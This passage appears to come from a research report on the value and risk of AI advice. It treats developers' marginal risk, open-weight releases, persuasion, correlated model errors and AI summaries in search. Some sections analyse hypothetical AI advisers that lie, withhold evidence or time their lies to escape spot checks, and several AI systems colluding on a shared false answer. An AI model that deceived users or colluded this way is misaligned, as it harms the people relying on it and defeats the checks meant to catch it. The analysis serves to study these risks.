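Loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, is closer to an accident. Murray and colleagues point out that their comparison with a world without AI applies differently here, because in that world the risk is zero. If one company's model has a 1% chance of causing such an event and a second company's model has an independent 1% chance, the combined chance is 1.99%, so the second model adds nearly as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues note that several uncontrolled systems might exchange code or make one another's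 behaviour worse, in which case the second could add more.

Some critics of marginal reasoning argue that if there are only three to ten leading developers, each is responsible for between a third and a tenth of the danger, and a tenth of an unacceptable risk of catastrophe may still be unacceptable. Dividing the risk this way works when the risks are small and independent, as with the two models at 1%, but less well when they are large. If each of three developers had an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first would add 50 percentage points, the second 25 and the third 12.5, for a total of 87.5%. The third developer would add only a seventh of the total risk, rather than a third.

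The risks may also be correlated, since developers use similar methods. If there is a 50% chance that a shared method is dangerous, and any developer who uses it will cause a catastrophe if it is, then the first developer adds 50 percentage points to the total risk and the others add none. In that case, dividing the total risk by the number of developers, as the critics do, doesn't predict how much one company's withdrawal would reduce it. But a marginal risk of zero is not reassuring when the total risk is 50%, and that total gives all the developers a strong reason to agree to stop.

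Another reply is that people who work for a leading developer usually justify it by their belief that they make a good outcome more likely, for instance through safety research, and seldom by claiming that they add little harm. Their justification holds only if the marginal benefit outweighs the marginal risk, and comparing risks alone can't show that it does.

### Open-weight models

Comparisons with other models are especially common in arguments over open-weight releases, in which a developer lets anyone download the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each such model with existing tools and with closed models. According to the framework, the added risk is minimal if the model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The framework acknowledges that most evaluations still don't make these comparisons systematically,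 more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method.

Under the framework, the amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model that equals them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance. Developers should also retest a model after material changes, such as new training data or new tools for it to use.

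Comparing an open model with existing closed models saves effort on models that add little, but the required level of testing then depends on how capable closed models are at the time. Suppose an open model would raise an attacker's chance of success by 4 percentage points over a world without AI. In January it exceeds every closed model and needs the most demanding tests. By June closed models have caught up, and it needs only the standard tests, although its effect relative to a world without AI hasn't changed.

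The comparison should also account for the closed model's safeguards. If they are good enough that an attacker gets only refusals, the attacker can't use the closed model's capabilities, and an open model that is equally capable may add the full 4 points. If they are weak, the open model may add nothing on the day of its release.

That zero may not last. A year later, the closed model's developer might repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. If nobody had released the open model, the risk would then fall by 4 points. But people would still have copies of the open model, so the risk would stay the same. The marginal effect of releasing the open model would have risen from 0 to 4 points, and its developer could no longer reverse the release.

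## Whether other sources limit an adviser's power to mislead

Marginal value measures how much an adviser that tries to be right adds to a person's other sources. An adviser may instead choose its answers to steer her toward a particular decision. The proposal claims that marginal value also measures this kind of influence. If that were true, an adviser that added little to her other sources could do her little harm.

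In the boiler example, an honest AI answer raises the householder's expected payoff by only 10 over a web search alone, yet she always orders the part the AI names. Suppose the AI knows which part has failed and always names the other one. If she trusts it as before, she orders the wrong part every time, and her expected payoff is 0, compared with 80 from the search alone.

The adviser has complete leverage here, because what it says decides what the householder orders, and it can give her any expected payoff from 0 to 100. The marginal value of 10 covers only the case in which the adviser reports honestly and is right 90% of the time.

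An adviser's leverage depends on how much people trust it, which can be more or less than its value warrants. An AI system that repeats a website adds nothing for a householder who would have read the website. But if she finds the AI more convenient and stops visiting the website, she will order whatever the AI names, and she could lose the full 80 if it is dishonest. A householder who distrusts all chatbots gives them no leverage, but loses the 10 that an honest one would have added.

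### Suspicion and independent checks

A recipient can allow for the possibility that her adviser lies. Suppose she thinks there is a probability ε that it always names the wrong part, and that otherwise it is honest and right 90% of the time. Its answer is then right with probability 0.9 × (1 − ε). If ε is above 1/9, this is lower than the search's 80%, so she should follow the search when the two disagree. If ε is above 7/9, she should order whichever part the adviser did not name, because an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right.

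If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the adviser is a liar, following it is still her best policy, because a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 80 give an average gain of 5.5. But if the adviser is a liar, she loses the full 80. A dishonest adviser can therefore have full leverage over even an ideal recipient, if she had good reason to trust it.

More sources protect her better than mild suspicion does. If two independent websites, each right 80% of the time, both name the pump, the odds in favour of the pump are 16 to 1. If a trusted adviser names the valve, that answer favours the valve by only 9 to 1, so she orders the pump. Both websites are right 64% of the time, so a lying adviser now succeeds in only 36% of cases. The table assumes she always believes the adviser is honest and weighs its answer accordingly.

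| Independent websites | Payoff without the adviser | With an honest adviser | With a liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 92.8 | 64 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 94.4 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 89.6 | 95.7 | 81.9 |

A second website raises the value an honest adviser adds from 10 to 12.8 and reduces the damage a lying adviser can do from 80 to 16. Marginal value rises while leverage falls, so neither can be used to measure the other.

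A third website makes the lying adviser more successful again. When the websites split two to one in favour of the right part, the odds that it is right are only 4 to 1, and the adviser's answer outweighs them. The lie fails only when all three websites are right, which happens 51.2% of the time. With a fourth website, the lie fails whenever at least three are right.

If both websites copied their advice from the same page, they count as one source. A householder who knows this gives them combined odds of 4 to 1, goes back to following the adviser, and loses everything if the adviser is lying. One who thinks they are independent overrules the adviser. This happens to protect her from a liar 80% of the time, but she also loses the 10 that an honest adviser would add. Her mistake would be much worse if the page had taken its advice from the liar. AI models often share sources and errors, and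 many people never check an answer.

Checking only some answers gives partial protection. If a user verifies one answer in ten at random and drops an adviser once she catches it lying, the adviser will on average tell about ten lies before it is caught. One that lies in every answer will last about ten answers, while one that lies once in a hundred will last about a thousand and can save its lies for the decisions that matter most.

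### Persuasion without a false statement

An adviser can also influence an ideal recipient who knows exactly what the adviser is doing. In the model of Bayesian persuasion that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the adviser commits in advance to a method of producing messages. The recipient knows the method and draws the correct inference from every message.

Suppose 30% of faults are in the valve and 70% in the pump, and a repair firm earns a commission on valves. Without advice, the householder orders the pump and has an expected payoff of 70. The firm offers a free test that it has designed to come out positive for every broken valve and for three in seven working ones. Out of 100 householders, 30 with broken valves and 30 with broken pumps get a positive result. Each of these 60 has an even chance of needing a valve, so a valve is as good a choice as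 a pump.

The test therefore raises the number of valve orders from 0 to 60. The householders' average payoff is still 70, because 40 of them correctly order a pump and 30 correctly order a valve. The test has changed most of their decisions without being worth anything to them, and nobody has said anything false. Kamenica (2019) notes that the same outcomes arise if the adviser doesn't commit to what it will say, as long as it publicly chooses how much to find out and can then only reveal or withhold verifiable facts.

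Another source helps a great deal in this case. If each householder also does the 80% accurate web search and the firm can't see the result, 38 in 100 order a valve without the test. The firm's best test raises this only to about 43, because a positive result has to outweigh a search that points to the pump, and the firm can't honestly give such strong results to many people.

### Several advisers with interests of their own

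Voters, judges and shoppers often hear from advisers who want different things, and many people expect the competition to bring out the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined whether it does when the advisers can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

They found that a sophisticated recipient may not need competition among advisers if she knows the relevant variables and what the adviser wants. She can treat silence as bad news, since a shop that doesn't show her a test result presumably has an unfavourable one. Competition is not generally enough to protect a less sophisticated or less well-informed recipient, but it can be if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. If one shop sells only pumps, another only valves, and each can prove a fault in the part it replaces, one of them will show her the proof. If both shops sell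 only valves, neither has a reason to tell her that the pump has failed.

If the shops can say anything without penalty, each will name the part it sells and she will learn nothing. Economists call such claims cheap talk. Vaccari (2023) studies equally informed advisers with conflicting interests and observes that a decision maker can rely on them when misreporting would lose them more than they could gain. But a chatbot usually loses little by making false claims.

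*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that cheap talk can still reveal everything when the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a city council must set separate budgets for buses and parks. A bus company wants too much spent on buses and a parks charity wants too much spent on parks, but both know the right amount for each. The council can ask the company only about parks and the charity only about buses. Neither has a reason to lie about the budget it is asked about, however strongly it feels about the other.

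This works only if the council knows what each adviser wants and their biases don't lie along the same line. If both advisers care only about the bus budget, every question the council could ask gives them a reason to mislead it. The choice between a pump and a valve has only one dimension. In Battaglini's 1999 draft, full revelation is sometimes possible in one dimension, but only if the decision maker holds contrived beliefs about what disagreement between the experts means. Full revelation breaks down once the experts have even a small chance of making a mistake.

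Competition can also affect which facts advisers choose to find out. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) assumes that advisers start with no private information and publicly choose which tests to run. In the valve example, a rival firm that sells pumps could retest the 60 householders with positive results and identify the 30 whose pumps are broken. Valve orders would then fall to 30, all of them correct. Gentzkow and Kamenica find that greater competition tends to increase the amount of information revealed.

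Their result depends on each adviser being free to choose any test, including one designed around the others' tests. A rival that couldn't retest those householders might be unable to correct the first firm's results. The earlier *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that fully opposed advisers reveal everything under certain conditions, but that competition can also leave the recipient worse off. A laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye (2021), also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, gives some support to the optimistic case. Participants playing two opposed advisers revealed more in total than those playing a single adviser.

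### Competition between biased AI systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when several biased AI systems can serve a user as well as one system that shares her interests exactly. Their condition is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs must stay close to the user's own payoff, apart from a constant. If u is the user's payoff, U₁ to U_k are the systems' payoffs, the weights w₁ to w_k are non-negative and add up to 1, and c is the constant, then for every action a and state y

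|w₁U₁(a,y) + … + w_kU_k(a,y) + c − u(a,y)| ≤ ε

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems built or sponsored by drug companies. Each system's payoff is higher when the patient gets better treatment, but also when the doctor prescribes its company's drug. Suppose three companies have one drug each, and a prescription for a company's drug adds 30 to its system's payoff. Every prescription gives exactly one system the extra 30, so the systems' average payoff is always the doctor's payoff plus 10. Subtracting 10 from that average gives the doctor's payoff exactly, so ε is zero even though every system is badly biased.

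Collina and colleagues prove that, in any Nash equilibrium, the doctor's expected payoff is then within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her. In a Nash equilibrium, no company can gain by changing its system while the others keep theirs.

The proof uses a hypothetical in which one company switches to a system that leads the doctor to the best treatment. She would follow its advice, and the outcome would be the same whichever company switched. In equilibrium no company gains by switching, so the weighted average of the companies' payoffs can't be higher after the switch than before. That average is within ε of the doctor's payoff both before and after the switch, so the switch can't raise her payoff by more than 2ε.

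The guarantee weakens if only two of the three companies have AI systems. An equal average then favours their drugs by 15 over the third company's, so ε is 7.5 and the doctor could lose up to 15. A bias that every system shares is worse, because no average can remove it. If each system gains 30 whenever the doctor prescribes an expensive drug, ε is 15 and she could lose up to 30. Commercial chatbots might well share a bias, such as one towards keeping people in conversation.

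The theorem also assumes that the user knows how each system behaves, that she responds optimally, and that an aligned system could lead her to the best action. Collina and colleagues have two other results that relax these assumptions. One covers a user who reports her beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, picks the better action. She does nearly as well as she would with an aligned system, provided that such a system could teach her roughly how good each action is. An aligned system can do this when its information and hers are substitutes in a suitable sense.

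In their other result, which needs no assumption about how information is distributed, the user tests every system and then uses only the best one for all her decisions. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) similarly finds that if advisers are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences, a recipient who picks one of them gets the full benefit of their information.

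Collina and colleagues' experiments mostly test whether the condition on payoffs is plausible. In one, a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for a person, and 100 rephrased versions of the prompt stood in for imperfectly aligned AI systems. All of them judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average of the 100 was substantially closer to the "person" than the best single version was. Results were similar for film ratings and for opinion surveys, which used real people's responses.

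A weighted average can't fit the data worse than the best single system, since it can put all the weight on that system, so only the size of the improvement is evidence. Rephrasing a prompt also probably produces random errors that cancel out more easily than commercial biases would. The researchers also simulated competition between biased systems for a user who picks the best one. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

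### Collusion

These results assume that each adviser acts alone. K. Eric Drexler argues that people could use even superintelligent question-answering systems on problems such as AI safety, because collusion among them "can readily be avoided". He made the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and adapted it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested system.

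Colluding systems can deceive a user who asks them all the same question only if they all give the same false answer. Any one of them can expose the others, and the user can reward it for doing so. The user can also make coordination harder by choosing systems with different training and keeping them from communicating. If each of ten systems independently has a 10% chance of telling the truth, all ten will lie only about 35% of the time.

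Critics object that sufficiently capable systems may be able to coordinate a lie without communicating. If they reason alike, each can predict which lie the others will tell, and they will either all tell the truth or all lie. The ten systems in the example would then maintain the lie 90% of the time. Neither side has a general proof, but the worry is greater for two similar systems than for a large and varied group, so the strength of Drexler's argument depends on whether developers can make systems that differ in the relevant ways.

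Another way to discourage collusion is to make one system's gain the other's loss. Collina and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal for AI debate in which two systems argue about a claim and a human picks the winner. The hope is that honesty will be the winning strategy because lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the systems' only goal is to win, they can't both gain from colluding, but they could if they also shared a goal outside the debate.

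### What checking cannot stop

Checking whether an adviser's statements are true doesn't reveal what the adviser left out. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a salesman who shows a furnace buyer a chart on which one model has low lifetime costs. The chart could be accurate even if the shop also had a cheaper model that the salesman didn't mention.

Suppose an adviser has ten independent clues about the boiler, each of which points to the faulty part 80% of the time. In about 62% of cases, at least two will point to the wrong part. The adviser can then show the householder only two of those. If she believes they are all the evidence, they give odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the wrong part and outweigh a web search that points to the right one. She could verify both clues and find nothing wrong with either.

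She would be safer if she knew the adviser had ten clues and asked for the rest. An opponent with the same evidence might also supply them. Battaglini quotes an account of the US House of Representatives' 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act, in which supporters of tighter rules talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and their opponents almost entirely about jobs and the economy. Because both sides spoke, Congress heard about both subjects.

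An adviser with personal data can choose different information to show each recipient, so an opponent may not know what each one has heard. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, show that recipients as well as advisers can benefit from this, since recipients may hear more about what matters to them. Whether recipients benefit depends partly on competition and on whether they are wary of how the adviser uses their data.

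Checking also does little against a small bias that affects many people. Suppose an AI system helps 10 million people choose between two equally good boilers, and they all follow its advice. The system recommends its sponsor's boiler 51% of the time, whereas an unbiased system would recommend it 50% of the time. The bias moves 100,000 sales from the rival manufacturer to the sponsor, but no buyer is worse off, so the value of the advice to each of them is unchanged. A regulator could collect the roughly 20,000 recommendations needed for an 80% chance of detecting the bias, but a buyer could not. In an election, 100,000 switched votes would change the margin between two candidates by 200,000.

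### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments measuring how far AI systems can move people's opinions when told to argue for one side. The experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, UK participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

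The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversations did. The human persuaders all had less effect.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

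The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The AI stopped being more persuasive than the debaters only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as they did. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under similar limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in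 the first two experiments, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is only a correlation across a small number of groups, but it is consistent with the AI's weaker performance under the limits.

Accuracy mattered much less, as true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. They were evidently poor at detecting false claims by themselves, so protection from being misled would have had to come from another source.

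In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI's influence therefore extended to a real decision, though one with little at stake.

These results show that an AI adviser can strongly influence people who already know something about an issue. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more beforehand (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). In the earlier UK trial, chatbots taught people about as much as a search engine did. The two studies used different models and measured different things, but together they suggest that a chatbot can be very persuasive even when it teaches people little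 more than a search engine would.

Each participant heard one side from one persuader, so the experiments don't show how much leverage would remain if people also heard from an opposing adviser. Changing one's opinion on a policy is also not necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have heard good arguments for the first time. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides had equally persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for.

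Most of the effect also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the opinion conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A single conversation may therefore have only a small lasting effect, but people who use a chatbot every day could be influenced many times, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects add up.

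## Why several sources can amount to one

Someone who asks five AI models which part of her boiler has failed may learn little more than she would from asking one. If the models were trained on the same web pages, a mistake on those pages can appear in all five answers. The same can happen when she checks a chatbot against a search engine, because many results pages now open with an AI summary.

### Counting independent sources

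Suppose she asks five models to estimate the cost of the repair and averages their answers. Each estimate has a random error with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error of the average has a variance of 1/5. They cancel less if they tend to go in the same direction. Their correlation, ρ, measures this tendency, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

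With a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.6)/25 = 0.68. The 5 stands for the estimates' own variances, and the 20 for all the ways of pairing one estimate with a different one. Independent estimates would reach a variance of 0.68 if there were 1/0.68 of them, so the five models count as about 1.5. For n models, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 2 models | 5 models | 100 models | Ceiling |
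|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.67 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the ceiling in the last column as 1/ρ. Two sources with a correlation of 0.2 are worth as much as an unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.6.

The formula applies to a plain average when every pair of sources has the same correlation and, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes, all the errors have the same variance. It leaves out any bias that all the sources share. If every model underestimates repairs by £100, the average will too, however many models she asks.

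The correlation must be between the models' errors, not their answers, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that ignoring this can make an accurate model's repeated answers look far more dependent than they are. The same problem seems to affect *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), which reports a correlation of about 0.52 between the outputs of five models. The formula counts the five as 1.6 independent models, but some of the correlation probably comes from the models being right about the same packages.

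*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes. There, the formula describes how much the share of votes for an answer varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose five models each name the faulty part correctly 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Now suppose that for 60% of boilers all five rely on one web page, which is right 80% of the time, and for the rest they judge independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.6, and the majority is right 86% of the time.

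A different pattern of errors can produce the same correlation but a worse result. Suppose that about 29% of boilers have misleading symptoms, and that each model gets these wrong 68% of the time and never makes a mistake on the others. Each model is still right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, but the majority is right only 76% of the time, so she would do better to ask one model. The majority does worse because most of the models are usually wrong on the misleading boilers and outvote the few that are right.

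### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

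Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These percentages can't be used as ρ in the formula, because they describe which wrong answer the models choose, whereas ρ also depends on how often the models are wrong on the same questions. Models can also easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, and two people who had never met might choose the same one. If an answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will also agree on answers it marks as wrong.

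Kohli (2026) estimated ρ in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors, ρ, was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

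The majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, and Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, whereas a unanimous answer from nine independent judges would have been nearly certain to be right. Some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings, since a third of the sentence pairs came from those on which the human readers disagreed most.

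The nine models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have replaced. If the link between accuracy and shared errors still holds, the newer models will not be more independent of one another.

AI models still disagree fairly often. Jordanova (2026) had five leading models rate claims that users had sent to a fact-checking platform, on a five-point scale from true to false. The models did not reach consensus on 63% of 997 claims, and on 23% the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points. Disagreement is useful to the recipient because it shows that at least one model is wrong, though models that agree may also be wrong.

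The findings on correlation matter when one model is used to check another. Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers and found that each overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. When both models made the same mistake, the marking model counted it as correct.

### Questions with no right answer

People also go to several models for ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and scored their similarity with software that compares the meaning of texts. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, compared with 10% to 20% for answers to unrelated requests.

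In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request will always share a topic and a form. When they paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8, a level that the earlier paper had treated as convergence. The earlier paper's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected human answers, so this work doesn't show whether people's answers would have varied more.

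Some answers do recur across models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But they also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so someone who wants different ideas may gain more by changing the request than by sending the same one to another model.

### Whether polling several models helps

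*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) asked five open models each yes-or-no question 25 times, for 125 votes per question. The questions covered common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. The researchers tried five ways of combining the votes, including simple majorities and weights based on the models' stated confidence. None of these methods was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and on the forecasts they all did no better than chance.

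Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether shared knowledge explained the agreement by showing models strings of random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These models therefore share some answering habits that don't depend on knowing facts.

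*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure on legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so this is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

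In Kohli's main test, the panel of nine did no better than the best single model, which was right 71.8% of the time. But a person with one question rarely knows which model is best at it. The nine models had an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel's vote was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than picking a model at random.

Polling also works better when there are many ways to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 answers from one strong model to each problem and used other models' answers to choose among them. On every benchmark where scores weren't already near the maximum, this method beat all others that didn't rely on knowing the right answer. On one benchmark, it was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the strong model's own most common answer.

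The benchmarks included competition mathematics, where the answer can be any of a large set of numbers, so two models that make different mistakes will seldom get the same answer. On a yes-or-no question, all the models that are wrong give the same answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that polling helps in mathematics because a separate program can check the answers. The jury result suggests that agreement can help even without such a program if wrong answers are scattered enough.

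Errors can also cancel in numerical estimates. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different companies estimate weights and prices from photographs. The median of their estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of the individual guesses, and the paper reports that combining the models worked better than using any one of them. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high. Asking the same model repeatedly, with a setting that made its answers more random, had no significant benefit.

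Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that a weighted combination of 15 models could beat every one of them. The models estimated the probability of events from a prediction market, and the main test used 94 questions settled after all the models' training had ended. Douven scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower is better. The plain average of the models scored 0.313, while a combination with weights learned from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241.

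Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so the plain average was worse than no forecast and the weighted one was only slightly better. Models tended to get more weight if their errors differed from the others', and their own accuracy made almost no difference. Nine of the 15 had negative weights, so the combination moved away from their forecasts. To copy this method, an ordinary user would need a record of how each model had answered similar questions in the past.

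### Search results that come from AI

A search engine used to be a clear alternative to an AI model, but the two have largely merged. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran the same 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025 as if from 243 countries and territories. AI summaries appeared in 7 of those places in 2024 and in 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of searches with a summary rose from 42% to 67%. The searches came from existing collections of real queries, so these shares may differ from what an average user sees.

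Worldwide in 2025, AI summaries appeared for 60% of searches phrased as questions and 12% of searches for a particular site. They are therefore more common when someone is looking for an answer, as she might be when using a search engine to check a chatbot. If the summary and the chatbot use the same or similar models, her second source may have the same errors as her first.

She could scroll down to the ordinary results, but AI tools have written some of those pages too. If a website used a chatbot to write its advice on boilers, the page will tend to confirm what that chatbot tells her. She can't easily tell that the page and the answer share an origin, whereas she would know this about two answers from the same chatbot.

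Summaries also draw on a narrower part of the web. Aral and colleagues found that summaries linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 most visited websites, and less often to small ones. The summaries' text was also less varied than that of ordinary results in every category of search. A retired engineer's small site may be the only one that describes an unusual boiler fault, and a summary is less likely than ordinary results to link to it.

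Those small sites may disappear if too few people visit them. In one analysis that Aral and colleagues cite, typically 80% of searches with an AI summary ended without a click on any result, compared with 60% of searches without one. They argue that publishers who lose visitors also lose the income that pays for reporting and research. AI companies send publishers more visitors than they used to, but by recent estimates not enough to make up for the loss. Neither the click data nor the argument about lost income shows how much less publishers now produce.

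Question-and-answer sites have an additional problem, because they rely on users for content and lose some of it when people ask a chatbot instead. If a householder posts her boiler problem on a forum, other people can later find her question and perhaps an answer, but they can't see what she asks a chatbot in private.

Losing another source can make AI look more valuable. In the original boiler example, the AI answer adds 10 for a householder who has searched the web. If the website behind the search result closes, the same answer adds 40. Her expected payoff is 90 in both cases, so she is no better off, and she has lost her only way to notice an AI error. If the AI also learned about boilers from that website, its answers about the next generation of boilers may get worse. A rise in marginal value is therefore good news only if the recipient's other sources are at least as good as before.

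### Counting the same evidence twice

People often treat sources that share evidence as if they were independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect. An ideal recipient would allow for the shared evidence.

Suppose that all five models that rely on a single web page for 60% of boilers name the pump. If the householder thinks they are independent, she will be 99.9% sure that the pump is at fault, when she should be only 84% sure. At 84%, an engineer who could identify the fault with certainty for a fee of 10 would be worth hiring, since he would raise her expected payoff by 16, but she would turn him down because she is too sure of the answer she has.

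Agreement among more models can justify less confidence. In this example, the justified confidence is 85% when three models agree but only 81% when ten do. Ten independent models would rarely all agree, so when ten models do, they have probably all used the same page.

Amin and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann as evidence that people systematically neglect correlation when they combine information from several sources. They also cite a study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions imperfectly with what they already knew. Other research they describe shows that a persuader can exploit correlation neglect to manipulate people's beliefs completely. But Levy and Razin found that correlation neglect can also improve election results, because voters who overrate their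 evidence rely more on it and less on their prior preferences.

Double counting is a penalty to subtract from an AI answer's marginal value. Amin and colleagues work out its effect on someone who treats the answer as completely independent of her own evidence. Her average squared error is then

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

As before, τ₀, τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the prior, the human's evidence and the AI's evidence, and λ is the overlap. The first term is the error she would have if the two sets of evidence were separate. The second term is the error added by the overlap, both from having less new information and from double counting.

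The surveyor estimating a repair bill has an error of 0.2 on her own. Suppose she and the AI each have 40 pieces of evidence, and half of the AI's are the same as hers. If she ignores the overlap, her error falls to 0.160. Perfect use of the answer would lower it to 0.158, so double counting does little harm. If 90% of the AI's evidence is the same as hers, perfect use would lower her error by 0.008, but double counting cancels that gain exactly. If the AI has only ten pieces of evidence and she already has nine of them, ignoring the overlap raises her error to 0.217, and she would do better without the answer.

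Amin and colleagues find that the effect of an AI's answer depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's evidence that the person already knows. If the overlap is less than half, the answer always helps her, however weak the AI is. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes her do worse and a stronger one makes her do better. At high overlap, her best choice is either to ignore the AI or to let it decide alone, never to combine its answer with her own evidence. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 0.9 for the surveyor.

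| Overlap | Surveyor alone does best | Surveyor with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Never | AI has up to about 107 pieces of evidence | AI has more than 107 |
| 0.7 | AI has fewer than 20 | AI has 20 to 48 | AI has more than 48 |
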